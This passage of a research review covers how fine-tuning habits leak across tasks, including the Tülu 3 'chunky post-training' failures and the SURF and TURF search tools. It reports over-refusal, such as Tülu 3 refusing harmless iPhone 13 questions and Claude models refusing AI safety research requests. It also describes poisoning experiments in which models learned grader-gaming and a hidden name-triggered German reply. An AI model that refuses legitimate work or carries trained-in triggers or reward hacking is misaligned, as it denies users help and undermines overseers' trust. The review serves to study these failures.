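TextVQA and ScienceQA differ in pictures, subject matter and difficulty as well as in answer style. *CRAM* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences by rewriting one dataset, ArxivQA, which asks about figures from scientific papers, in four answer formats with matching prompts. Training a model on any one format severely lowered its accuracy on the other three, and its answers were often right in meaning but in the wrong form. Because the questions had the same content throughout, unfamiliar subject matter cannot explain the drop.

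Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with sequential training in *ProtoAda*. In one sequence, the pictures stayed the same while the required answer format changed between a brief description, a detailed description, a short answer, multiple choice and yes or no. In the other, the answer was always a brief description and the source of the pictures changed. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell in both sequences, but substantially more when the format changed. The *SAME*, *CRAM* and *ProtoAda* studies all come from one group at Nanjing University, and each introduces a method for reducing this kind of interference, so replication by another group would be useful.

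Other studies put more weight on the content. *MLLM-CTBench* (2025) examines the reasoning that models write before their final answers and attributes forgetting mainly to knowledge degrading within those steps. Changing the answer format would not correct an answer that is wrong because of faulty reasoning. The two findings are compatible if the balance between format and content depends on the tasks, since *CoIN* combines very different answer formats and scores them by exact match.

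An older study, *Task Formulation Matters When Learning Continually* (2022), examines the output prior more directly. Its models chose answers with a classifier, so they could not reply in the wrong form, but the frequency of each answer still varied from task to task. The more the answer frequencies of two consecutive tasks differed, the more the model forgot. These differences did not explain all of the forgetting. The answer frequencies for questions about animals and about sports differed equally from those for questions about interiors, yet sports caused 1.88% more forgetting.

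### Describing writing that was not there

A format habit learned on one task can make answers on another task false. He, Guo and colleagues (2023) described an early case in *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models*. They trained the model BLIP2 to caption ordinary photographs from the Flickr30k dataset, and then trained it on TextCaps, where the captions mention text visible in the picture. When the model captioned Flickr30k photographs again, it tended to say that some object had a word on it, even when the picture contained no writing. After a further stage of training on VQAv2, where the answers are short, its captions became shorter.

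He and colleagues illustrate this with one test image and do not say how often it happened. Apart from such details, the captions were still roughly correct. A scorer that only separates wrong form from wrong content could not easily classify the invented writing, which is a factual error that probably came from a habitual phrase. He and colleagues suspect that the model had never learned to follow instructions in general and was only fitting the answers of one dataset at a time.

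### No competition for the latest task

Sequential training produces a larger effect than we would expect in an ordinary training mixture, where examples of the target task keep correcting the model. When training on TextVQA made "a" more likely than "A", there were no more ScienceQA examples to reverse this. In a mixture, the model could learn to use capitals for ScienceQA and lower case for TextVQA, and the wording of the *CoIN* prompts makes the two tasks easy to tell apart.

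He and colleagues' results suggest that mixing a little earlier data into later training greatly reduces forgetting. Across five tasks, plain sequential training gave an average forgetting score of 49.22 points. When they stored 1% of each earlier dataset and mixed it into the later stages, the score fell to 4.79. Starting from a model already trained on a mixture of tasks also helped. On a second sequence of four tasks, average forgetting was 41.94 points when they started from BLIP2 and 23.94 when they started from InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP2 tuned on many tasks together. Most of the improvement was on Flickr30k captions, where the final score rose from 33.43 to 79.91.

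*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compared text models before and after instruction tuning with current methods and found only low to moderate forgetting. But a model can keep its knowledge and still pick up a habit from another task, as the ScienceQA results show.

The design also measures leaks in only one direction, from later tasks to earlier ones. A habit from ScienceQA might affect TextVQA too, but training on TextVQA would remove most of it before the first test. When tasks are mixed, both influence the model throughout training, so either could be the source of a leak. He and colleagues still measured 4.79 points of forgetting when earlier data stayed in training. This could come from lost knowledge or from answer styles that the stored examples failed to correct, and the scores alone can't distinguish them.

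## Failures traced to one dataset in a mixed training set

When developers shuffle all their datasets together, training on each dataset counteracts habits learned from the others, but some habits still leak. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found several such leaks in the Tülu 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by training Llama 3.1 on the Tülu 3 data. When they asked Tülu 3 when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples in its supervised training data reject false claims in the same kind of question, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model had learned to associate denial with the form of the question, so it denied true claims as well.

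Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training. Developers assemble the data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and the model also learns whatever else sets a chunk apart from the rest. Because the Tülu 3 data is public, the team could look for the source of a habit and retrain models without that source. They retrained models for only two habits, and the evidence for the others comes from matching answers to training data or from altering prompts.

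### Searching for misplaced behaviour

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) automatically searches for prompts that trigger a normal behaviour in the wrong context. It doesn't need access to the model's weights or training data. It starts from a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and builds prompts from short descriptions called attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues extracted their attributes from the prompts in the Tülu 3 data.

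In each round, one language model typically writes 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes. The model under test answers them, and a judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100, where anything above 70 is a clear failure. The search keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight for the next round:

w(a) = Σ score(j), summed over the kept prompts j that include attribute a

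Later rounds draw more often on attributes that keep appearing in failures. A search usually settles after 5 to 15 rounds. Separate searches settle on different kinds of prompt, so the team typically ran 15 searches in parallel.

### From a bad answer to the training data

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) traces a bad answer back to the training examples that may have caused it. Beforehand, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. TURF then groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters by meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as one feature.

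One model writes several descriptions of a bad answer without being told what is wrong with it, and another picks the three that best account for the failure. For each of the three, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers and counts how often each feature appears in the matching training prompts. The suspected trigger is whichever feature of the failing prompt has the highest count. In one example, a user asks for an explanation of the merge sort algorithm in ten words or fewer and without code, and the model gives a long answer with code. Among the 1,000 matches, 847 prompts mention a programming concept, 312 mention Python and 3 are in Korean.

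A high count shows only a correlation, and TURF does not adjust it for how common a feature is across all the data. If half of all training prompts were polite, politeness would score about 500 for any habit unrelated to it. If the model failed on a polite prompt, politeness could then outrank a rarer feature that was the real trigger. Altering the prompt is a stronger test of whether a feature causes the failure, and retraining is stronger still.

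### Prompts that resemble the wrong dataset

Murray and colleagues altered prompts to test a behaviour of Tülu 3 involving LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting formulas. NuminaMath, one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, makes up 6.8% of the training mixture. LaTeX appears in 23% of its prompts but in only 0.07% of prompts in the other mathematics datasets. About 65% of NuminaMath's answers use SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run code, so it may write a SymPy program and then make up the output.

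This makes LaTeX an almost perfect indicator of whether a problem came from NuminaMath. Even if the other mathematics datasets were together five times as large as NuminaMath, more than 98% of the mathematics prompts with LaTeX would come from NuminaMath. If a model has learned a separate output prior for NuminaMath and recognises the dataset by its LaTeX, it should use SymPy more often whenever a prompt contains LaTeX.

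Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from another dataset, MetaMathQA. Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the outputs it invented for the SymPy code were often wrong. The added LaTeX did not change the meaning of the problems, so harder mathematics cannot explain the fall.

They ran a similar test with the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which contain phrases such as "You will be shown" and ask for answers like "YES" or "No". They put 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, into this layout but left out any request for a short answer. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and many were a single word with no working. Accuracy dropped by 14%, though the paper does not specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the original score.

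Accuracy probably fell because the model stopped writing out its reasoning before answering, as with Krishna and colleagues' arithmetic-trained model. As a control, Murray and colleagues gave the same questions to Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. Its answer length and accuracy hardly changed, so the new layout did not make the questions harder in general. But Qwen2-7B and Tülu 3 differ in much more than extraction data, so a version of Tülu 3 trained without that data would have been a better control.

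Ornate wording in a prompt can also lead Tülu 3 to answer with code. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the Tülu 3 data, with 85% of those uses in one coding dataset, CodeAlpaca. When a language problem used such terms, Tülu 3 solved it with code. TURF linked code-heavy answers to formal and elaborate vocabulary with a count of 831 out of 1,000. This is the closest of the Tülu 3 cases to a leak between unrelated tasks, since the language problem had nothing to do with programming. It is also one of the less well-supported cases, because Murray and colleagues did not retrain the model without CodeAlpaca and gave an example of the behaviour but not its rate.

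### Habits attached to a name or a topic

Tülu 3 is trained to say that Ai2 made it on 220 prompts, or 0.02% of the mixture, yet it sometimes names Ai2 as the maker of other companies' models too. TURF's count here was 212 out of 1,000, a low share but close to the total number of such prompts in the data.

Tülu 3 also refuses a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. The model probably had the information, since the phone came out in 2021 and Llama 3.1's knowledge ends in December 2023. In this case the team found the source with a simple keyword search, which turned up several training examples where the assistant refuses to give technical details of the phone.

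Some odd behaviour comes from bad training data. One training example answers "How can I ignite passion for reading in my child?" by beginning a story called "Alex's Literary Adventure". Murray and colleagues found many examples like it, and Tülu 3 answers some simple questions with fiction about 8% of the time. Here the model is mostly doing what it was trained to do with ordinary questions. In the invention and iPhone cases, the training answers were reasonable for their own prompts and became wrong only when the model applied them elsewhere.

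### Retraining without the suspected source

The simpler of the two retraining experiments concerns a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often puts at the end of mathematics answers. More than 100,000 training examples follow this pattern, and the phrase appears in 93% of the training answers to mathematics problems with two numbered parts. Murray and colleagues trained models on different amounts of this data, some with the phrase and some with it deleted. Models fine-tuned entirely without the phrase never used it, so it did not come from pretraining. Adding examples without the phrase made it less frequent.

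This is a very simple output prior, because the rate at test time depended on the balance of examples in the mixture. It is weaker evidence of a leak between tasks, since the phrase came from two-part mathematics problems and appeared on problems of the same kind.

In the other experiment, Murray and colleagues returned to inventions. The 250 or so rejections are part of CoCoNot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to push back when a user is wrong. They varied the number of these rejections and added varying numbers of questions about true inventions with proper answers, then measured how often each model denied a true invention. Removing rejections and adding true examples each reduced the denials.

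All the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the correction preserved the behaviour the dataset was meant to teach. If some of these models were trained without any invention rejections, the 250 examples were hardly needed to teach it.

Finally, Murray and colleagues varied the number of rejections again, with and without the rest of CoCoNot in the mixture. Models denied true inventions less often when the rest of CoCoNot was left out. Since that part consists of other kinds of prompt, this is a leak from a wider set of tasks, shown by the with-and-without comparison that the definition requires. They take this as a sign that datasets interact.

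The word "interact" may be too strong. The two sources interact only if the invention rejections have a larger or smaller effect when the rest of CoCoNot is present. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the rejections raised the denial rate from 0% to 20% without the rest of CoCoNot and from 10% to 30% with it. They would add 20 points either way, so there would be no interaction. Murray and colleagues describe the difference as a change in the background rate of rebuttals, which is compatible with two effects that only add up.

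They report no repeat training runs with different random seeds. This is partly offset in the experiments that vary the number of examples, because a steady trend across several models is unlikely to come from chance in one run. The comparison with and without CoCoNot is less reliable if the gap between the two curves is small.

In *idSCD* (2026), Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues applied the same kind of comparison more systematically, though to text classifiers instead of models that write answers. They used groups of datasets with shared labels, such as several collections of text labelled by emotion. For each dataset, they trained one model on the whole group, one on the group without that dataset and one on that dataset alone. They then measured how closely each model associated particular keywords with each label. Subtracting the associations of the model trained without a dataset from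 those of the model trained on the whole group gives the change due to that dataset.

This change resembled the associations of the model trained on that dataset alone more than those of models trained on other datasets. The resemblance separated matching from non-matching pairs without error. A dataset can therefore leave a recognisable trace in a model trained on a mixture, even when the other datasets teach the same labels. However, these internal associations may not always be strong enough to change the model's answer.

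Some habits are harder to trace to a source. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested several attribution methods on the fine-tuning data of Ai2's OLMo models. For most behaviours, removing the examples the methods flagged worked no better than removing random examples. Training on coding problems alone could reproduce some of the model's general habits as an assistant. The Tülu 3 failures may be unusually easy to trace because they involve distinctive words and layouts.

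### Prompt form, answer form or topic

The table sorts the main Tülu 3 cases by what sets off the habit.

| Habit | What sets it off | Kind of trigger | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes SymPy code it cannot run | LaTeX in a mathematics problem | Prompt form | Altered prompts |
| Gives one-word answers | Layout of an extraction task | Prompt form | Altered prompts |
| Writes code for a language problem | Ornate vocabulary | Prompt form | Match with training data |
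| Ends with "I hope it is correct" | Two-part mathematics problem | Prompt form | Retraining |
| Denies true inventions | "When did X invent Y?" | Prompt form and topic | Retraining |
| Credits other models to Ai2 | Question about a model's maker | Topic | Match with training data |
| Refuses harmless questions | "iPhone 13" | Topic | Keyword search |

Prompt form is the trigger identified most often, partly because of the methods used. TURF always returns a feature of the prompt, and altering a prompt tests only the prompt's effect. If a habit spread because two tasks required the same form of answer, neither method would identify that as the cause.

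The effect of the rest of CoCoNot is the best hint that the answers play a role. Most of its prompts are not about inventions, but many of its answers also contradict the user or decline a request. The model may have become more likely to contradict users in general. If so, the experiment does not show whether the cause was the answers' similar wording or their similar stance towards the user.

Another test supports the idea that the prompt plays a role in the invention case. Murray and colleagues placed other exchanges before the question about a true invention. Every type of exchange made the model deny the invention less often, including examples in which the assistant rejected a false invention. If the model had been imitating its recent answers, those rejections should have made it deny more often. The team's explanation is that the model learned the habit from short questions with nothing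 before them, so any added text made the prompt less like the training examples.

### Later training and larger models

After SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains Tülu 3 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then rewards answers that software can confirm as correct. Ai2 released the model produced by each stage, so Murray and colleagues could track several habits from one stage to the next.

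In one case, the model tended to give shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian than in English. In another, the phrase "Write a Python function" made the model skip its usual opening sentence and start with code. In a third, a long story around a mathematics problem changed the layout of the solution. Later training strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but they generally did not disappear.

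The SymPy habit also persisted after RLVR, even though RLVR included mathematics and the invented outputs lowered accuracy. RLVR can only discourage mistakes that the model makes during RLVR itself. If few of the RLVR problems resembled NuminaMath's prompts, the model would have had little chance to unlearn the habit, but Murray and colleagues do not test this.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more dependent on the form of the prompt. In a deliberately simple setup, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* presents identical questions with two different formatting tags. Training on questions with one tag reduced performance on questions with the other to zero. Preference training can also add side effects. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced one in OLMo 2 7B to particular training examples and reduced it by retraining the model without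 them.

Murray and colleagues compared three habits across the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3, which were all trained on the same SFT data. All three models had clearly learned the habits, though the smallest showed them most consistently.

### The search on commercial models

Murray and colleagues also used SURF on six commercial models from late 2025. They searched for five behaviours in the wrong context: writing code, staying analytical when the user is in distress, using mathematics, contradicting the user, and refusing a harmless request. For each model and behaviour, the table gives the percentage of the final 75 outputs that were real failures.

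| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Analytical | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

The paper describes contradictions and refusals as the highest-scoring behaviours for nearly all models, but in the table, analytical failures average 65% across the seven models and contradictions only 33%.

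These percentages don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. With typical settings, 15 searches of 5 to 15 rounds generate between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts, and the table covers only 75 outputs from the top of the final lists. Each round also concentrates on the kinds of prompt that have already caused failures. A score of 100% for refusals means that the search filled its list with unjustified refusals, but the model might refuse one harmless request in ten or one in several thousand.

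Low scores are equally hard to interpret. SURF's search found almost no unjustified refusals by Opus 4.5. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found Opus 4.5 refusing some legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. On a fixed set of such requests, the Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% and Opus 4.6 refused 14%. SURF built its prompts from attributes of the Tülu 3 data, so it may never have tried a request of this kind. The fixed set does give a refusal rate, but only for requests like those it contains.

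The failures that SURF found were repeatable. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each search, rewrote each one 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, except in the mathematics searches. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, which are long instructions that precede a conversation, greatly reduced the failure rates of the Claude models, so users of the Claude app would probably see these failures less often than they occurred in the tests.

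In one failure that was especially easy to reproduce, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 5+8=13?" and answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In 20 attempts each, it always answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". (It also always answered "No" to "Is 2+5≠7?", where "No" is correct.) Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in the wording that would explain the difference.

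The behaviour looks very similar to Tülu 3's denial of true inventions. Perhaps Haiku's training included many false statements to correct and too few true ones to confirm. Testing this would require searching the training data and retraining the model without the suspected part, and outsiders can do neither. Several of the paper's authors work at Anthropic, but the paper does not trace any of Claude's failures to its data. Ai2 does publish the individual preferred and rejected answers used to train Olmo, and outside researchers used them to find examples associated with an unwanted change in behaviour.

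### Failures that developers traced themselves

Developers can search their own training data, and two companies have published what they found about newer models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it began to answer.

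Anthropic followed this up and reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. On those examples, guessing the user's first language from slight cues helps the model predict the answer, which lowers the loss. On a real English prompt, the same guess leads to a reply in the wrong language. This explanation is convincing, but confirming it would require training a model without the faulty pairs.

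The system card also reports that Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published safety experiment, when a prompt included the tag that the experiment used to mark the model's private reasoning. Anthropic believes the model had trained on many transcripts released with the experiment. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally mentioned the same instructions but did not follow them. The final version mentions them much more rarely, although Anthropic did not specifically try to remove this behaviour.

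After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this habit to an optional personality called "Nerdy". By the time of GPT-5.4, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The reward for training Nerdy gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

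The reward applied only with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the word rose during training by almost the same proportion with and without them. In most of the Tülu 3 cases, something in the prompt resembled the source data. Here the habit also appeared without the instructions that distinguished the source prompts, which is closer to a general change in what the model tends to output.

This leak began in reinforcement learning and then entered the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as training examples, and a search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins or gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did.

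OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so there was no matched model trained without the reward to compare it with. Tracing such a habit to individual answers would be even harder. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested attribution methods for reinforcement learning and found that one result reversed with a fresh sample of answers from the same model.

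## Why a shared output format could carry the behaviour

Murray and colleagues linked most of the Tülu 3 failures to something in the prompt, but the effect of the wider CoCoNot data was a hint that the answers matter too. A habit might spread between two tasks because both need the same form of answer. In the invented fact-checking example, the model could learn to favour "No" on yes/no questions in general, including the reading questions. To do this, the model must infer the form of the answer from the prompt, because it chooses its first word before any of the answer exists.

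### A small linear model

The following model is only an illustration, and no experiment has shown that language models work this way. Suppose a program reduces each prompt to a few features that are either on or off, and adds up the weights of those that are on. The total is the strength of a habit, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). Every yes/no prompt turns on a format feature with weight f. Each category also has its own feature, and the source category's has weight s.

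Training on the source alone requires the format's weight, f, and the weight of the source's own feature, s, to sum to 1. Many pairs satisfy this, including f = 1 with s = 0. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the pair with the smallest sum of squares, f² + (1 − f)², which is f = s = 1/2. An untrained category in the same format has a weight of zero for its own feature, so its total is the format's 1/2.

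Now add n other categories in the same format, all trained to give 0. Each needs a weight w of its own with f + w = 0, so w = −f. The sum of squares becomes

f² + (1 − f)² + nf²

Setting its derivative to zero gives 2f − 2(1 − f) + 2nf = 0, and so f = 1/(n + 2).

| Other categories (n) | Format weight f, and habit in an untrained category | Source's own weight s | Habit in the n trained categories | Habit in an untrained category with a different format |
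|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

A category with plenty of training data should show little of the leak, because its own weight settles at −f and cancels the format's contribution. A category with little data is more vulnerable to it. Training usually stops short of a perfect fit, and we can model this with a penalty λ on large weights. If the target category has m examples and f stays fixed, minimising m(f + w)² + λw² leaves a habit of f + w = fλ/(m + λ). Half the leak remains when m = λ, and a tenth remains when m = 9λ.

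Ambiguous prompts are vulnerable to the leak even if their category has plenty of data. A prompt that activates its category's feature at only 40% strength gets 40% of the correction, so 60% of the leak remains.

The zeros in the last column depend on a simplification. Wang and colleagues' mT5 carried its true/false answers over to translation, which needs a completely different answer format. The toy model can allow for leakage between formats if we add a feature that every prompt turns on. With one source and no other data, the smallest-weight solution gives a third of the credit to each of the three features. An untrained category gets 2/3 if it shares the source's format and 1/3 if it does not. These fall to 2/19 and 1/19 if the training data also includes eight other categories in the same format. The format account then predicts only that a habit leaks more readily between tasks with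 the same format.

The account also applies only to habits within a format, such as a lean towards "No". It can't explain leaks of the format itself, such as answers in French or with box coordinates, because the target task didn't share that format.

### When clean data strengthens a habit

As n grows, the source's own weight rises from 1/2 towards 1. Adding other data should therefore weaken the habit on prompts that share only the format, and strengthen it on prompts that share something distinctive with the source. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports the strengthening effect in real models.

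In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the stated grading criterion of a small task. These "poisoned" examples came with a system prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. The "clean" examples were the model's own answers to other tasks from the same dataset, under an ordinary assistant prompt. They then asked the fine-tuned model unrelated free-form questions and had a judge model count the misaligned answers.

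Under the grading prompt, the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, a model trained only on poisoned examples did so 6.7% of the time, and a model trained on a mix of four clean examples to every poisoned one did so 15.7% of the time. Each training set had 970 examples, so the model trained on the mix behaved worse after seeing only about 194 poisoned examples. Under the ordinary prompt, it gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time. Clarke and colleagues did three runs per setting and measured each run at the point where its rate under the grading prompt was highest.

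They explain the effect with a regression model that also has two competing features. One is the task, which includes both the kind of request and the format of the answer. The other is the trigger, which is whatever marks the poisoned prompts, such as the grading prompt. On chat prompts that contain the trigger but not the task, the model shows this share of the trait:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

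Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a, because a trigger such as a name is a small part of the prompt.

With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. It rises to 63% with 5,000 clean examples of the same kind and to 76% with 100,000. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

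A copy of Qwen3-8B that had been told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Another copy, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time. Training for the same number of steps on Michael's lists alone still produced no German, so longer training does not explain the change.

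The toy model shows the same shift if we make the format feature stronger than the category features. If the format feature has strength v and there are n other categories, the format's share of the habit is v²/(1 + (n + 1)v²). At v = 3, that share falls from 90% with no other categories to 11% with eight, while the source's own share rises from 10% to 89%.

Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that other data does not always dilute a leak. The free-form questions had little in common with the training tasks, so the toy model would give them a score of 0 if only format mattered. They still triggered the habit because they came with the source's cue. A larger mixture may therefore reduce a leak on ordinary prompts but increase it on prompts that resemble the source. The Tülu 3 failures fit this pattern, since LaTeX and the "When did X invent Y?" form were such cues.

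Testing a dataset on its own, as Krishna and colleagues did, could also miss a leak that appears only in combination with other data.

The kind of clean data also mattered. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the original clean examples, the rate was 9.7% with general instructions, 8.8% with coding data, 7.6% with science and logic questions, and 6.0% with mathematics problems, the last slightly below the rate for poisoned data alone. Clean data worked best when it matched the poisoned data in task and format, but task and format changed together, so we can't tell how much of the effect was due to format.

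A test on images suggests that a shared output format is not enough. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier to label the digits 0 to 4 as "7" whenever a white patch appeared in one corner, then tested it on other digits with the patch. Without clean training data (correctly labelled digits with no patch), it labelled 9.8% of them "7". Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%. Both sets used the same output format, so the difference came from the kind of input.

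Neither regression model covers everything that affects training. The German habit did not appear when Clarke and colleagues replaced the usual optimiser, AdamW, with plain gradient descent. This matters for the toy model too, because its smallest-weight solution assumes plain gradient descent. Clarke and colleagues' equation also doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

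### Separate outputs for each task

If sharing an output format causes much of the damage between tasks, giving each task its own output should reduce it. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) compared separate and shared outputs in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, using T5, a model that treats every task as turning one text into another. In the older design, all tasks share the part of the model that reads the prompt, but each has its own output layer, or head. A head for a two-label task can only produce those two labels. In the text-to-text design, a single decoder writes the answers to every task.

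The two designs gained and lost on largely the same tasks. Compared with training on each task alone, training on all the tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, lowered the same five of its nine scores and raised the same three in both designs. The sentiment score rose in one design and fell in the other, by no more than about 0.3 points.

Mueller and colleagues report an average loss of nearly 2.5% on GLUE in both designs, but the individual scores they print average to a loss of 0.9 points with separate heads and a gain of 1.0 point with the shared decoder. By either calculation, sharing the output did not increase the loss.

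They also tried an intermediate design with a separate text decoder for each task. The fully shared decoder did better on average, scoring 75.55 against 73.15 on GLUE and 60.45 against 57.44 on a more varied set of nine tasks. Part of the GLUE gap came from two tasks on which the separate pretrained decoders did badly.

These results make it unlikely that a shared output is the main cause of accuracy losses between tasks, but they are weaker evidence about leaks. Every task had its own training data, and the toy model predicts little or no leak in that case. Mueller and colleagues also measured accuracy but did not count how often each label appeared, so a shift from one label to another could have gone unnoticed.

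Another result is that describing the tasks in more meaningful language in the prompts could make negative transfer worse, even though it can help a model with tasks it has not trained on. This may be because natural descriptions make the tasks look more alike than arbitrary tags do, which would weaken the category features in the toy model.

### Labels from the wrong task

A model that writes its labels as text can answer with a label from another task. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2022) note in *ML_LTU at SemEval-2022 Task 4* that T5's developers raised this possibility but never saw it happen. But when Adewumi and colleagues fine-tuned T5 to detect patronising language, the model sometimes gave answers that were not among the permitted labels. They suspect that these came from earlier training, in which T5 had learned many tasks in the same text-to-text form.

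The wrong answers were more common in the first epochs, and sometimes they did not occur at all. The toy model predicts this early peak, since the leak is largest before training on the target's own examples corrects it. This could also explain why T5's developers never saw the problem, if they tested their models only after enough training on each task.

Adewumi and colleagues also found that wrong answers became rarer when they replaced the labels with numbers. This could support the format account, because only the form of the answer changed. But single digits may simply be easier to learn. The researchers also don't report the rates of wrong answers for either kind of label.

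In any case, looking for impossible labels can't reveal a lean towards one valid answer, which is where a shared format should matter most.

### Output templates in prompts

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied output formats inside the model, though they used worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a simple task, such as repeating a word or writing it in capitals. While the model processed the prompt, they replaced its activations (the numbers it computes at each position) with average activations from another task. They counted a transfer when the model gave the correct answer for the other task.

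The example answers carried most of the information about the task. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the activations at the answers in a word-repeating prompt, the model wrote the word in capitals 94% of the time. Replacing the activations at the example inputs had no such effect. Replacing them at a single position never produced capitals either, even though a simple classifier could identify the task perfectly from the activations at some of those positions.

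Cheng and Zhang then paired tasks that perform the same operation but write the result differently. Transfer was 0% between writing a word in capitals and writing it in capitals with a full stop, and also between giving a word's length as "5" and as "five". They conclude that the model stores a template for the output, not the abstract operation.

The 0% scores are weaker support for this than they seem. When both tasks put a word in capitals, only the full stop could transfer, so a score of 0% shows that the model did not adopt the other task's format. It can't show that a difference in format blocked the operation, because the model was already performing it.

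There were also exceptions. Transfer was 90% between repeating a word with and without a comma, and 95–100% between sentiment tasks that used different words for the same labels. Cheng and Zhang attribute these exceptions to compatible templates, and they judge compatibility partly by the number of tokens in the answer. But the capitals task transferred to the number-doubling task in 100% of cases, with no transfer in the other direction. They attribute this to the narrower range of possible numeric answers. Because templates can be compatible or incompatible in several ways, it is hard to predict which pairs should transfer.

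The experiment suggests that a model can represent the form of its answers internally, which must be true if a shared format carries the behaviour. It doesn't show that fine-tuning links learned behaviour to that representation. The replacement affects a single prompt and doesn't change the weights, whereas a leak from fine-tuning appears even when the prompt contains no examples.

### Shared internal components

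Tasks could also interfere because they rely on the same parts of the model, even if their answers take different forms. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four models on sentiment labelling, question answering or translation. They estimated which internal connections mattered most by corrupting the input and approximating each connection's effect on the output. For every pair of tasks, they compared the overlap between the 400 most important connections with the change in performance on the second task after training on the first.

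When the tasks were of different kinds, overlap correlated positively with the size of the loss in all four models, with a correlation of 0.5 in GPT-2 Small. To test whether the shared components caused the loss, Li and colleagues froze them and fine-tuned only the rest of the model. In all nine combinations they tried, performance on the second task was better than with ordinary fine-tuning, by between 2.05% and 84.34%.

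This test goes beyond correlation, but it needs a control. Freezing part of a model limits how much it can change, so freezing the same number of randomly chosen components might also have protected the second task. Li and colleagues don't report that comparison for this test or say how well the partly frozen models learned the first task.

Overlap also doesn't explain why the damage is so uneven. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B on the sentiment dataset SST-2 and two translation datasets.

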